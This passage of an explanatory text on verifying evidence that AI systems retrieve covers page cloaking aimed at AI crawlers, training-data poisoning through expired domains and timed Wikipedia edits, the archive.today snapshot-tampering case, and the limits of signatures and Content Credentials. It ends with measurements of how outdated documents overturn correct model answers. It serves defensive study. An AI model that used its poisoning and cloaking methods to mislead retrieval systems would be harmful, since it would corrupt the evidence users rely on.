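To detect cloaking, a developer can fetch the page several times, both as an AI crawler and as an ordinary browser, and compare the passages that matter. One fetch under each identity isn't enough, because many pages change between visits. Suppose a system fetches the Northmoor guideline twice under each identity, in alternating order. If both crawler fetches return "fifteen" and both browser fetches return "five", the number varies with the visitor's identity. If the number changes from visit to visit regardless of identity, the cause is something else, such as two servers holding different editions.

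An outside auditor can miss cloaking that depends on network addresses. If the server checks where a request came from, an auditor who uses an AI crawler's name but connects from an office will get the ordinary page. The AI company can run a better test by sending one request from its crawler's usual network and another from a household connection. But the household request has to hide that it comes from a crawler, which many publishers want to stop crawlers from doing. *Get In, Decide, Prove* lists signed requests, which would let automated visitors prove who they are, among the proposals for repairing relations between sites and agents. Signed requests would help honest publishers decide which visitors to admit, but they would also help cloaking sites identify AI crawlers more reliably.

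Comparing a page from different vantage points doesn't help if everyone sees the same false version. It can also suggest deception where there is none, because AI systems alter the pages they retrieve. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measured how AI search agents retrieve pages from test and public sites. The agents fetch pages on demand, rewrite them, and reuse the result for later questions, so publishers can't predict when a correction will reach users, and users can't see how old or complete the text behind an answer is. If an answer disagrees with the live page, the agent may have read an older or shortened copy. A developer can find out which only by keeping the exact text the model read and the time it was fetched.

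### Lapsed domains and well-timed edits

Kirchner and colleagues cite research in which almost a quarter of the links to COVID-19 dashboards had broken one or two years after the dashboards' release. Some links break because an owner stops renewing a domain. Anyone can then buy it, and every old citation of the site leads to the buyer's pages.

Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Large image datasets often consist of a list of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. The content at those addresses can change after the list is compiled. They called attacks that exploit this "split-view poisoning" because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content.

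Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought enough expired domains in 2022 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. That share is about 40,000 images, at 0.15 cents each. The estimate covers old training sets and does not measure the chance of misleading a retrieval system today. But the same weakness exists wherever a developer approves a web address and fetches from it later. They also point out that attackers already bought expired domains routinely to exploit the trust that people still placed in them.

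The proposed fix is to publish a content hash, a short value computed from the content, alongside each address. The downloader computes the hash again and discards anything that doesn't match. This catches every substitution, but it also discards a page whose owner has corrected a spelling mistake or changed an advertisement. Hashes therefore suit finished documents better than regularly updated pages.

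For ordinary web pages, domain history is a less strict check. Registration records usually show when the current registration began. If that date is later than the developer's approval of the site, someone may have bought the domain after it lapsed. An archived copy can show whether the site's subject changed at the same time, such as from a hospital to an online casino. But the subject stays the same if the buyer copies the old site and changes one number. Domain history can also miss a change of owner if the domain never lapsed, because the original date may remain and privacy services often hide the owner's name.

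#### Catching the moment of the copy

Carlini and colleagues described a second attack, frontrunning poisoning, which doesn't require lasting control over a page. Many developers work from Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, and the official snapshot procedure reads articles in a predictable, documented order. An attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular article and insert a false statement just before. Even if editors remove the statement from the live page within minutes, as they often do with vandalism, it remains in the snapshot. The Wikipedia estimate that Zou and colleagues cited also comes from this work.

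The researchers proposed reading the articles in random order, or leaving time for editors to review changes before the snapshot becomes final. Simple arithmetic shows why both would help. Suppose editors remove a false statement after 30 minutes. An attacker who can predict the snapshot to within a few minutes will almost certainly get the statement into it. If the snapshot reads the article at a random moment during ten days, which contain 14,400 minutes, the chance is

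30 / 14,400 ≈ 0.2%

The attacker could try again, but each attempt gives editors another reason to watch the page or block the account. With a delay, the snapshot might include only versions that have stood for at least a day, which would exclude a 30-minute edit. Neither fix stops a false statement that nobody notices for weeks. A delay also holds back corrections, so the snapshot will be slightly more out of date.

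### The archive.today case

A web archive can help with these problems by showing what an address contained on a given date, but readers have to trust whoever runs the archive. In February 2026, Wikipedia editors found that the operator of a major archive had changed saved pages during a personal dispute.

Archive.today, whose operator is anonymous, has saved web pages on demand since 2012. People often use it to read articles behind paywalls, but it also preserves much of the evidence for published fact-checks. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam examined 1,991 fact-checking articles about the war in Ukraine in 2023. These articles contained about 6,000 links to archived pages, and 44% of those links went to archive.today, more than to any other archive. AI systems also read it. In 2025, the journalist Henk van Ess documented a case in which ChatGPT retrieved an article from *The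 Economist* through archive.today.

#### The dispute with a blogger

In August 2023, Jani Patokallio published a post on his blog, Gyrovague, about the archive's funding and the aliases that people had linked to its operator. About 10,000 people read it over the next two and a half years. On 10 January 2026, the archive's webmaster emailed Patokallio asking him to take the post down for a few months, but the email went to his spam folder.

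At about the same time, code appeared on archive.today's CAPTCHA page that made each visitor's browser send a search request to Patokallio's blog about three times a second while the page was open. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which tries to overload a site with requests from many computers. Patokallio gives this history in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*. He is a party to the dispute, but anyone could inspect the code, and a Hacker News user reported it before he wrote about it.

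#### The request for comment

The fullest account of Wikipedia's response is Mitchsavl's report *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, in *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. An editor pointed out the suspicious code on 5 February. Two days later, the community opened a request for comment, a public discussion that editors use to settle contested questions.

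At first the argument was about safety, because some editors didn't want to send readers to a site that used their browsers in an attack. The main objection was that archive.today held the only surviving copy of many sources. As a compromise, some editors suggested a tool that would fetch the snapshots, remove the attack code and store the result on Wikipedia's own platform. That would have protected readers' computers, but the tool would also have copied any false wording in archive.today's text.

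On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had altered some snapshots, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with Patokallio's name. Gyrovague reports that the archived articles had nothing to do with Patokallio, and that the alias was probably the name of a real person who had once asked the archive to remove some content. The change made Patokallio appear to have commented on one blog post, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*.

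Editors found the changes by comparing texts. One of the original posts no longer existed, but Patokallio had quoted a sentence from it on his blog, and the quotation had the other name where the snapshot now had his. An editor also pointed to a copy of the altered snapshot in Megalodon, a Japanese archive. This copy became important when the operator reversed the changes, because anyone who then checked only archive.today would have seen nothing wrong.

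The discussion, in which more than 200 editors took part, closed on 20 February with a consensus to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually add the site to Wikipedia's spam blacklist. One commenter on the *Signpost* report complained that it closed just over seven hours after news of the tampering. Mitchsavl dates the first evidence to two days before the closure, which would have left more time for discussion, but still not much for a decision of this size.

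#### Replacing 695,000 links

About 695,000 links on some 400,000 pages led to archive.today, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. For each link, editors could use the original page if it was still online, find a copy in another archive, or cite a source that needs no archive, such as a printed one. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of the links were irreplaceable, which would be about 104,000 links, but doesn't explain how the estimate was made.

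Heise online names the Internet Archive and Ghostarchive as safer alternatives to archive.today. The Internet Archive is a well-known non-profit, but Kirchner and colleagues list Ghostarchive's operator as unknown, so moving a link from archive.today to Ghostarchive replaces one anonymous operator with another. Nobody has accused Ghostarchive of tampering, but nobody had accused archive.today of tampering with its snapshots before February either.

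Critics of the ban argued that the known alterations were a single, unusual case. The archive had about 500 million saved pages in 2021, and almost all of them may well be accurate. Mitchsavl replied that an operator who alters snapshots to win a personal dispute could change many more with an automated tool. Mitchsavl's argument is stronger for Wikipedia's purposes, because readers can't tell which snapshots have been altered. A copy that survives only on archive.today is still useful, because it can lead a researcher to a printed edition or a witness. An AI system could likewise treat such a copy as a reason to search further, without basing a verdict on it alone.

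#### Redirection and a global ban

The French Wikipedia soon followed the English one, but an administrator declined to ban archive.today across all Wikimedia Foundation projects without a wider discussion. Gyrovague reports that around 11 June, archive.today then began redirecting people who clicked its links on Wikipedia to the website of the *Tehran Times*. This was a form of cloaking based on the page a visitor came from. In response, Wikipedia stopped passing on that information, so archive.today could no longer tell Wikipedia readers from other visitors.

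An anonymous user then threatened to delete every saved page that Wikipedia linked to. On 15 June, Wikimedia added archive.today and its other addresses to a global blacklist. The threat showed that whoever runs an archive can delete evidence as easily as alter it, which is another risk of relying on a single archive.

### What comparing archives can miss

Comparing a page's copies in two archives reveals when the operator of one archive has changed its copy. The comparison is less effective against the owner of the original page, who can sometimes influence both copies. Kirchner and colleagues tested two ways an owner could do this on the eight archives they studied, and each archive was vulnerable to at least one.

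First, the owner can deceive the archives while they save the page. One method is cloaking. Another exploits the fact that archives tend to drop a page's own security rules, so code that stays inactive on the live site runs in the saved copy. This second method worked on all eight archives. If several archives save the same false version, a system that counts matching copies will treat their agreement as confirmation.

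Second, the owner can change a snapshot after the archive has saved it. Many archives keep a page's code so that, for example, an old map still scrolls. An owner who prepares the page in advance can make this code load new content whenever someone opens the snapshot. The method worked on seven archives, though during the study Megalodon fixed the flaw in its main view but not in a second one. It works only on pages prepared this way, so an outsider couldn't use it to rewrite a newspaper's archived article. A company or politician could use it to withdraw a past statement without leaving a trace.

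Archive.today was the only archive that resisted these later changes, because it removes all working code from its snapshots. It gave the best protection against page owners but none against its own operator. A developer choosing an archive therefore needs to check both its technical security and whether its operator can be trusted.

A program that reads a snapshot's stored text without running any code should avoid most changes made after the page was saved, although it may miss genuine text that the code was meant to display. This does not protect against cloaking at the time of saving. To detect cloaking, someone has to compare the archived page with what an ordinary visitor saw on the same day.

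Kirchner and colleagues point out that a page's owner may block the archives that resist alteration and allow only those that don't. When a page concerns a disputed statement, its absence from one archive is therefore weak evidence of innocent neglect. Old snapshots may also be open to alteration. Research from 2017 found isolated cases in the Internet Archive where a snapshot still loaded some content from a domain that had since expired, so a buyer of the domain could alter the saved page.

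Two saved copies of a page may differ for harmless reasons. News sites often revise articles without announcing it, and Kirchner and colleagues cite research in which the revisions frequently went beyond spelling and style. Snapshots taken days apart can therefore differ even when both are faithful. Comparing copies saved within minutes of each other avoids most of this confusion, but few pages have such copies.

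A difference between copies also doesn't show which one is wrong. A third copy may help, but only if it was made directly from the original page. If archive A saved the Northmoor guideline from the hospital's site, and archives B and C both copied it from A after A's keeper changed "five" to "fifteen", all three copies will contain the same error. They effectively count as one source, like the five copies of one press release.

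Copies from different archives can't be compared when only one archive has the page. Legoktm (2026), in *Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia*, suggests that Wikipedia's editors make and upload copies themselves. An editor would save the page with a browser extension and mark the passage that supports the citation. Readers would see only that passage, which should reduce objections from copyright holders, while editors could open the full copy once they had made a few edits. Because editors would save pages in their own browsers, sites that block or deceive archive crawlers would find it harder to tell them from other visitors.

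An editor could still upload a false copy. Legoktm argues that every upload would belong to a named account, so the community could trace a forgery and block its author, as it already does with false edits. That deters repeated forgery but doesn't prevent the first one. Legoktm isn't planning to build the archive, and in August 2026 knew of no working replacement for archive.today. Even a single archive would be safer if it gave an independent party a content hash of each page on the day it saved the page, because anyone could then detect a later change without a second copy.

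## Proving who published a text and that it is unchanged

Comparing two copies of a text can show that they differ, but not which one the publisher issued. If the publisher attaches a few short values to the text, any reader or program can use them to check whether a copy matches what was issued, without trusting whoever stored it.

### From a hash to a public log

Suppose that on 3 March Northmoor Hospital publishes a notice saying "Give the antibiotic for 5 days." In April, an AI system retrieves a copy from a company that collects medical notices. At some point between publication and retrieval, someone changed the 5 to an 8.

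A content hash can detect the change. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one digit of the text gives a completely different result. A cruder check, such as the sum of the digits in the hospital's notice, is easy to fool because someone could raise one digit and lower another by the same amount. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the system has the hash from 3 March, it can compare it with the hash of the April copy and reject the copy because the two differ.

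But a hash doesn't show who made it. Whoever changed the notice could compute a new hash for the false text and publish the two together. *Revision-Bound Evidence Cuts* (2026), a proposal for tying evidence to exact records of its sources, warns against treating hashes that a system computes itself as publishers' signatures. A developer's own hash shows that a document has not changed since the developer stored it, but the document may already have been false.

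A digital signature links the hash to the publisher. The hospital generates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, raises numbers to a power and keeps the remainder after a division. In a toy version, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. If the notice's hash is 4, the hospital computes this signature:

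4⁷ mod 33 = 16

Here "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature with the public key:

16³ mod 33 = 4

The result equals the hash of the genuine notice, so the check passes. The altered notice has a different hash, say 19, so it fails the check. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to derive the private key from it.

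The failed check shows that this isn't the text the hospital signed, but not which digit changed, who changed it or why. A program that replaced curly quotation marks with straight ones would cause the same failure. The system should fetch the notice again from the hospital before drawing any conclusion about the guideline.

So far, only the hospital vouches for the date on the notice. To support that date, the hospital can send the notice's hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time it arrived. This trusted timestamp proves that the notice existed by then, although the hospital may have written it years earlier. The timestamp helps if someone steals the hospital's private key in June, because notices with a March timestamp predate the theft and the thief can't get a March timestamp for a new forgery from an honest service.

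A signature and a timestamp leave one more gap, because the hospital could sign two conflicting notices and show each to different readers. An append-only public log makes this visible. Anyone can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. The operator combines the hashes of the entries in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four notices with hashes h₁ to h₄:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

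h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

H is the hash function. Changing any notice changes the root, so outsiders who saved the earlier root will see the difference. To prove that the third notice is in the log, the operator supplies only h₄ and h₁₂, which a reader combines with the notice's own hash to recompute the root. In a log of a million notices, each proof needs about 20 hashes. The hospital can also search the log for notices it never signed, which would suggest that someone else has its key. All this works only if readers refuse notices that are missing from the log.

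Software developers already use these tools together. For example, the download page for Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a free software library, shows the file's SHA-256 hash. It also shows which code repository and automated process produced the file, and the file's entry number in Sigstore, a public log for signed software. Ordinary web pages rarely include similar information.

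### Bad evidence with a valid signature

A wrong number in a signed notice passes every check, like the clerk's error in the annual report. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) examined four signed packages that each bundle a report with its sources and rules for using it. All the listed hashes matched the files. Rhodes and Kang conclude only that the files are consistent with the list, and say they have not validated the signers' identities or the facts. Their company makes the package format, so they had little reason to understate what its signatures prove.

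A thief who has the hospital's private key can sign "8 days", and the signature check will pass too. To stop this, the hospital has to discover the theft and revoke the key, which means publicly declaring it no longer valid. The program that checks the signature then has to look up the revocation. If either step fails, the forgery still passes.

Anyone can also generate a new pair of keys and label it "Northmoor Hospital". Checking a signature shows that it matches the key, but not that the key belongs to the hospital. For that, readers rely on a certificate, which is a statement linking a key to a name, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The reader's software keeps a trust list of the authorities it accepts. An unknown party's signature can still match its key, so a system that reports only "signature valid" would give it the same status as the hospital's.

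The signature on the hospital's outdated 2019 guideline also stays valid, so the signed text would have to state the period when the guideline applies, or the system would have to look for later editions.

### Why a secure web connection leaves no proof

A browser that loads Northmoor's website over HTTPS, the standard secure connection, already checks the site's certificate. However, a saved recording of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the site sent.

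At the start of the connection, the server proves its identity with its private key, and the browser and server agree on temporary secret keys. They use these keys to protect the page because this is much faster than signing everything. Only the browser and server hold the keys, so if the browser receives a valid message that reads "5 days" and didn't write it, the message must have come from the server. But the browser's owner could use the same keys to produce an equally valid message that reads "8 days", so a third party can't tell whether the server or the browser's owner wrote a given message.

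A signed web archive lets readers check that a saved page hasn't changed since the archive signed it. The archive's crawler saves the page, computes hashes of the saved files and signs the hashes, ideally with a trusted timestamp. The signature is the archive's, not the publisher's, so it proves only what the archive claims to have received. An operator willing to alter pages, as archive.today's was, could alter one before signing it.

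Notarised web sessions are meant to prove what a website sent, without needing the site's cooperation or knowledge. In the TLSNotary project's method, the reader and an independent notary each hold only part of the session's temporary keys and do the calculations together, so neither alone can forge a message from the server. The notary signs a record of the encrypted session without reading the page, and the reader can later reveal selected parts of the session.

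The proof fails if the reader and notary collude, and their joint calculations slow the connection. A notarised session also records only what the server sent to one visitor. If the site shows AI crawlers a different version from the one people see, the notary will certify the crawlers' version. Notarisation is therefore most useful for a disputed page that may soon disappear, when a developer needs evidence that outsiders will accept. For routine retrieval, storing the fetched text with its hash and a timestamp takes less work, but outsiders must then trust the developer about where the text came from.

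### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a specification that packages these tools for media files. Its Content Credentials attach a manifest to a file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed assertions about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. For a photograph, the assertions might be that a certain camera took the picture on 3 March and that an editor later cropped it.

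*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes three checks that a program performs to validate a file's credentials. The program looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signature comes from a party with a valid certificate on a trust list, and compares the file's hash with the one in the manifest. If all three checks succeed, the file is the one the signer described. The report stresses that this doesn't make the content true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that a valid manifest can document a file's chain of custody without establishing that the depicted event happened.

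The signer also decides what to assert. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) shows that a misleading label may differ little from an honest one. The researchers used C2PA's own software to attach manifests to AI-generated images. Some manifests declared the use of AI. Others described the image as edited in a photo program and omitted the field for its origin. Both kinds were valid because the specification doesn't require that field. The researchers signed with certificates they had issued to themselves, which should fail a trust-list check, but a signer on the list could make the same omission.

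Credentials are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot, saving the file in another format or uploading it to most platforms removes them. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence that a file is genuine or fake.

#### An independent security review

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tested versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification and software built on it. It concluded that C2PA doesn't meet its own security claims and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

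In one of their examples, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image with its key, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validation program still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

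Timestamps had a different weakness. The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it. If the timestamping service is honest, the replacement can only be later than the original. It still correctly shows that the file existed by the new date, but validators display that date without warning that it may not be the first, so a reader could mistake an old file for a new one.

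A signature may also leave parts of a file unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone did not sign the location data, and Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location without causing an error. Credentials can stop working even when the file is unchanged. An image from an Arizona government trial passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later.

Young and colleagues are more optimistic. They say C2PA's certification programme, launched in 2025, provides a basis for reliable validation because it controls which products and certificates are on the official list. Golaszewski and colleagues counter this kind of argument by saying that certification relies largely on what companies report about their own products. The Nikon test supports their objection, since certified programs gave different results for the same file. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, which may explain some of the optimism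 in its report, although the report openly discusses other weaknesses. Some of the critics' suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 of the specification and in the Pixel 10 Pro, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

A developer who retrieves signed files should check revocation separately and compare important fields with the publisher's own page. The system should also store the result and date of each check, because a file that passes today may fail after a certificate expires.

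#### Plain text and web pages

Most retrieved evidence is text, which C2PA supports less well than images. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the standard covered text only in formats with room for metadata, such as PDF and Office files. The specification has since gone further. According to Encypher, which maintains the library mentioned above, version 2.4 defines three methods:

| Type of text | Where the manifest goes |
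|---|---|
| Web page (HTML) | In the page's header, or in a separate file to which the header links |
| Source code, Markdown and similar files | In a marked comment or opening block, directly or as a link |
| Plain text | In invisible characters at the end |

The plain-text method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between versions of the preceding symbol. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so a program can write any manifest as a string of them. A 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 invisible characters, even to a one-sentence notice, but it can survive copying and pasting.

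In *Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this use violates the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee discussed the method's fragility and security in January 2026 and recommended closer contact with C2PA. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible. C2PA's guidance also allows publishers to keep manifests in a separate repository, which avoids hiding anything in the text.

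A retrieval system could easily destroy any of these credentials. It usually strips a web page down to its visible words and cuts them into passages, and it may delete invisible characters because they can hide instructions to the model. The system therefore has to check the signature on the complete page before making these changes, and record the result with each passage. A specification and two libraries make this possible, but they aren't evidence that many publishers sign their pages.

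### Making genuine content look false

Young and colleagues describe "reversal attacks", which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. In one example, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph, such as erasing a small mark. The tool adds a truthful manifest stating that AI modified part of the image. A website that shortens this to "AI-modified" gives people a reason to dismiss the photograph. The proposed remedy is to show which area changed, with a small picture of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

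The report covers images, audio and video, but the same trick should work on text. Someone could have an AI editor change a comma in Northmoor's notice, then circulate the result with a truthful label saying that AI edited it. A system that rejects AI-edited documents would then discard the correct five-day rule. More simply, an attacker could change one character in a signed copy so that the signature check fails. A system that treats every failed check as proof of a lie would then reject a correct statement. When a check fails, the system should look for an intact copy instead.

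The report describes an attacker who takes a screen capture of an AI-generated image and uses a stolen certificate to sign it as a camera photograph. A validator can detect this only if someone has reported the theft and the trust list is up to date.

Young and colleagues also considered whether a second signal could restore lost credentials. A watermark hidden in the image can carry a reference to a manifest stored elsewhere. They listed 60 possible combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, which are hashes that tolerate small edits. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of those depended on a valid manifest whose hash matched the file. Some combinations are much more common than others, so the share of real files that would pass could differ from a third. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and leaving weaker signals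 to investigators. They say an ordinary offline camera can't provide high confidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with the signing software.

Text has no equally good second signal. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks and that short texts are especially hard. Once a passage loses its signature, a system has to find the original again.

### What AI platforms record

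*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of four large AI platforms: Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. All four can record which documents a model retrieved and which it cited, but none offers cryptographic provenance for the retrieval corpus. A customer can see that an answer cited the Northmoor guideline, but can't use the platform's record to prove that the stored guideline is the one the hospital published.

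Ansari's paper, dated 10 September 2026, relies on saved copies of the companies' documentation, so it may miss features released since. Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it later, but the evidence those models read has no comparable protection. This gap probably isn't due to any difficulty with signatures, since both companies already use them.

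*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) surveyed 27 platforms for running models and agents. Of these, 11 produced provenance records by default, three produced them on request and 13 produced none. Several of the default records identify an item by its storage address instead of its hash, so they have the same weakness as the image datasets that listed only web addresses. The survey covers models and software more than retrieved documents.

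Even a tamper-proof record of citations wouldn't show which documents the model relied on. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives each retrieved document one of four labels, based on whether the answer cites it and whether it influenced the answer. A model may cite a hospital's signed guideline but take the number it gives from an unsigned blog, and the signature check would still pass.

Official guidance already recommends more than these platforms offer. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to track where their data comes from, verify it with hashes, sign trusted revisions and keep an append-only record of changes. It also discusses the attacks on web datasets that Carlini and colleagues described. The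 advice isn't binding and mostly concerns data that organisations collect and control, so it is easier to follow for a company archive than for live web search. In January 2025, the NSA and partner agencies had also published guidance favouring Content Credentials. One of the researchers who later found many faults in them works at the NSA, but that review isn't official guidance.

A company can follow much of this advice without waiting for its platform. It can hash each document on arrival, store any publisher's signature beside it, and check the hash again before the model reads the text. For individual passages, it can use the same kind of hash tree that public logs use. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes an earlier system, Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches a signature and a proof from such a tree to each retrieved passage. The system withholds a claim if any passage supporting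 it fails the check.

### Adding a committee of experts

Liu and colleagues think that knowing where a document came from isn't enough. In their system, which is unrelated to the TrustRAG filter tested alongside GLAD, experts score each document before anyone can retrieve it. The system stores hashes of the documents and their scores on blockchains, which are append-only records that several organisations maintain together.

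Each expert gives a document a score from 0 to a maximum, which is 10 in the prototype. The system keeps the votes secret so that nobody can bribe or punish an expert for a particular vote. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the vote came from a registered expert who hadn't already voted on the document and that the score is within the permitted range, without revealing the expert or the score. A group of computers then adds the hidden scores together, and no single computer sees an individual vote. The document's credibility is

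w = S / (n × S_max)

where S is the sum of the scores, n is the number of experts and S_max is the maximum score. If 20 experts award 150 points in total, the credibility is 150 / (20 × 10) = 0.75. The search then ranks documents by a weighted sum of credibility and similarity to the question:

score = α × similarity + β × w

If both weights are 0.5, a planted page with a similarity of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2 scores 0.55, while a guideline with a similarity of 0.8 and a credibility of 0.9 scores 0.85. The committee therefore judges the content, which a signature can't do. Users can also recompute the ranking and check that the search service didn't alter a score or leave out a document.

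That judgement can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues state as an assumption that "Scores ≠ Truth", since a high score means only that the experts approved the document. Their proofs depend on enough committee members being honest, and the researchers don't claim that honest experts will recognise a false document. An obsolete guideline also keeps its high score unless the experts vote again.

The computing time looks manageable. On a laptop, producing the proof for one vote took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods. Adding up the votes took about 1.1 seconds, whether there were 20 or 100, and nearly all of that time was spent confirming that enough committee computers had authorised the result. This work happens when documents enter the collection, so it doesn't delay answers to users' questions.

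The evaluation doesn't measure the experts' time, which is probably the larger burden. If five experts spent ten minutes each on every article in a collection of 670, the size of the Icelandic one, they would need about 558 hours in total, and every revised article would need new votes. This could be reasonable for drug guidelines. Liu and colleagues list news among the possible uses, but the method suits breaking news poorly because readers want answers before a committee can meet.

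They also tested the parts separately on a simulated blockchain, with no real experts or planted documents, and never measured whether answers became more accurate. The experiment shows the cryptography runs at an acceptable speed, but not that the committee protects anyone from false evidence. A single hospital could instead have its own specialists approve documents and record their decisions in a signed log. The blockchain helps mainly when several organisations share a collection and don't trust any one of them to keep the record.

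### Treating unsigned pages fairly

Most web pages have no signature that a reader can check later. A system that accepted only signed pages would exclude most small publishers and many witnesses. Young and colleagues worry that as credentials spread, people will grow suspicious of everything without them, including recordings of human rights abuses made by people whose equipment could not add credentials.

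Like missing news coverage, a missing signature is evidence against a page only when a genuine page would be expected to have one. Suppose a page claims to come from Northmoor, and the odds that it is genuine are 9 to 1 before the signature check. If Northmoor signs 98% of its notices and a forger can't sign as Northmoor, a missing signature multiplies those odds by 0.02, to 0.18 to 1, which is about a 15% probability that the page is genuine. If the page instead claims to come from a small clinic that has never signed anything, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

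A missing signature is weaker evidence of forgery when the signature could have been lost in copying. Suppose the Northmoor page came from a collector that strips signatures from half of what it copies. A genuine notice would then arrive unsigned 51% of the time, and a missing signature would lower the probability that the notice is genuine only to 82%. These figures are invented, but they show why a system should fetch the page from the hospital itself before treating the missing signature as a warning.

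It also helps to record four results instead of a simple pass or fail:

| Result | What it means | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, known signer | The signer issued this exact text | Accept the origin, then judge the content |
| Valid, unknown signer | Someone with this key issued the text | Check whether the site has used the key before |
| No signature | The origin is unproven | Judge the page by its address, history and other sources |
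| Failed check | The text or signature has changed, or the certificate has a problem | Find the cause and fetch the original again |

The method in the second row lets small publishers take part without a place on an official trust list. A village newspaper could publish its own key on its website and sign every article with it. A system that has seen the same key for three years can verify that the same party is still publishing, though not the editor's legal name. If someone buys the newspaper's lapsed domain and copies the old site, they won't have the private key, so the system can detect the change even if the pages look identical. The original editor can replace a key by signing the new one with the old. Hosting companies could handle all this automatically, as many already do with HTTPS certificates.

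A hosting platform's signature is much weaker evidence about an author. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) examined ten AI search platforms and found that their citations often went to sites where anyone with an ordinary account can publish. If such a site signed every page, the signature would prove that the page came from the site, but false posts would be signed just like honest ones. The record would also have to identify the account and, ideally, show how long it had existed.

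For the same reason, signed pages shouldn't automatically rank above unsigned ones. A seller can sign a list of best products that puts its own first, while an independent reviewer with a small website may not know how to sign a page.

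## Outdated and withdrawn evidence

An outdated document is genuine, so it passes checks on who published it and whether anyone has changed it. The system also has to check whether the rule was in force, or the fact was true, on the date the question concerns.

### Old documents that still apply

A document's age is a poor guide to whether it applies. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) had a language model write questions about German statutes, with answers that depend on which version of a provision was in force. Experts validated the resulting 312 questions. In one, a police officer stops a driver on 3 March 2017 who smells of alcohol, and orders a blood sample without asking the judge on duty. Today the police may order the sample themselves in such a case, but that rule took effect on 24 August 2017. The older text therefore applies, and the officer's order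 was unlawful.

In another question, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination on 20 February 2025. The civil code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since 1 January 2025. A legal commentary from December 2024 would give the wrong answer, even though it would be only two months old.

One document can also contain both current and outdated statements. Northmoor Hospital's 2019 guideline, for example, could have an outdated number of days but good advice on allergies. *NuggetIndex* (2026), a proposal for storing facts individually for retrieval, points out that a 2018 document may contain a fact that stayed true until 2022, while a 2023 document may describe events from 2020.

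### How often an outdated document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which an official source had reversed its position: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They used the end of the *Chevron* doctrine as an example of such a reversal. Each case has a question, a current answer, a former answer and a short document supporting each answer.

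They first asked a model each question without any document and kept only the questions it answered correctly. They then added the outdated document and asked again:

poisoning rate = answers that stopped being correct / answers that were correct without the document

This isolates the harm that retrieval does. It differs from the system's overall error rate because it excludes questions the model would have got wrong without retrieval.

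The main comparison used medical questions and two small open models. It counted 53 questions for Llama-3.1-8B and 51 for Qwen2.5-7B.

| How the prompt presented the outdated document | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| With its year and no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| With its year and the label "most current", but no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| With its year and an instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
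| With its year, the label and the instruction | 66% | 76% |

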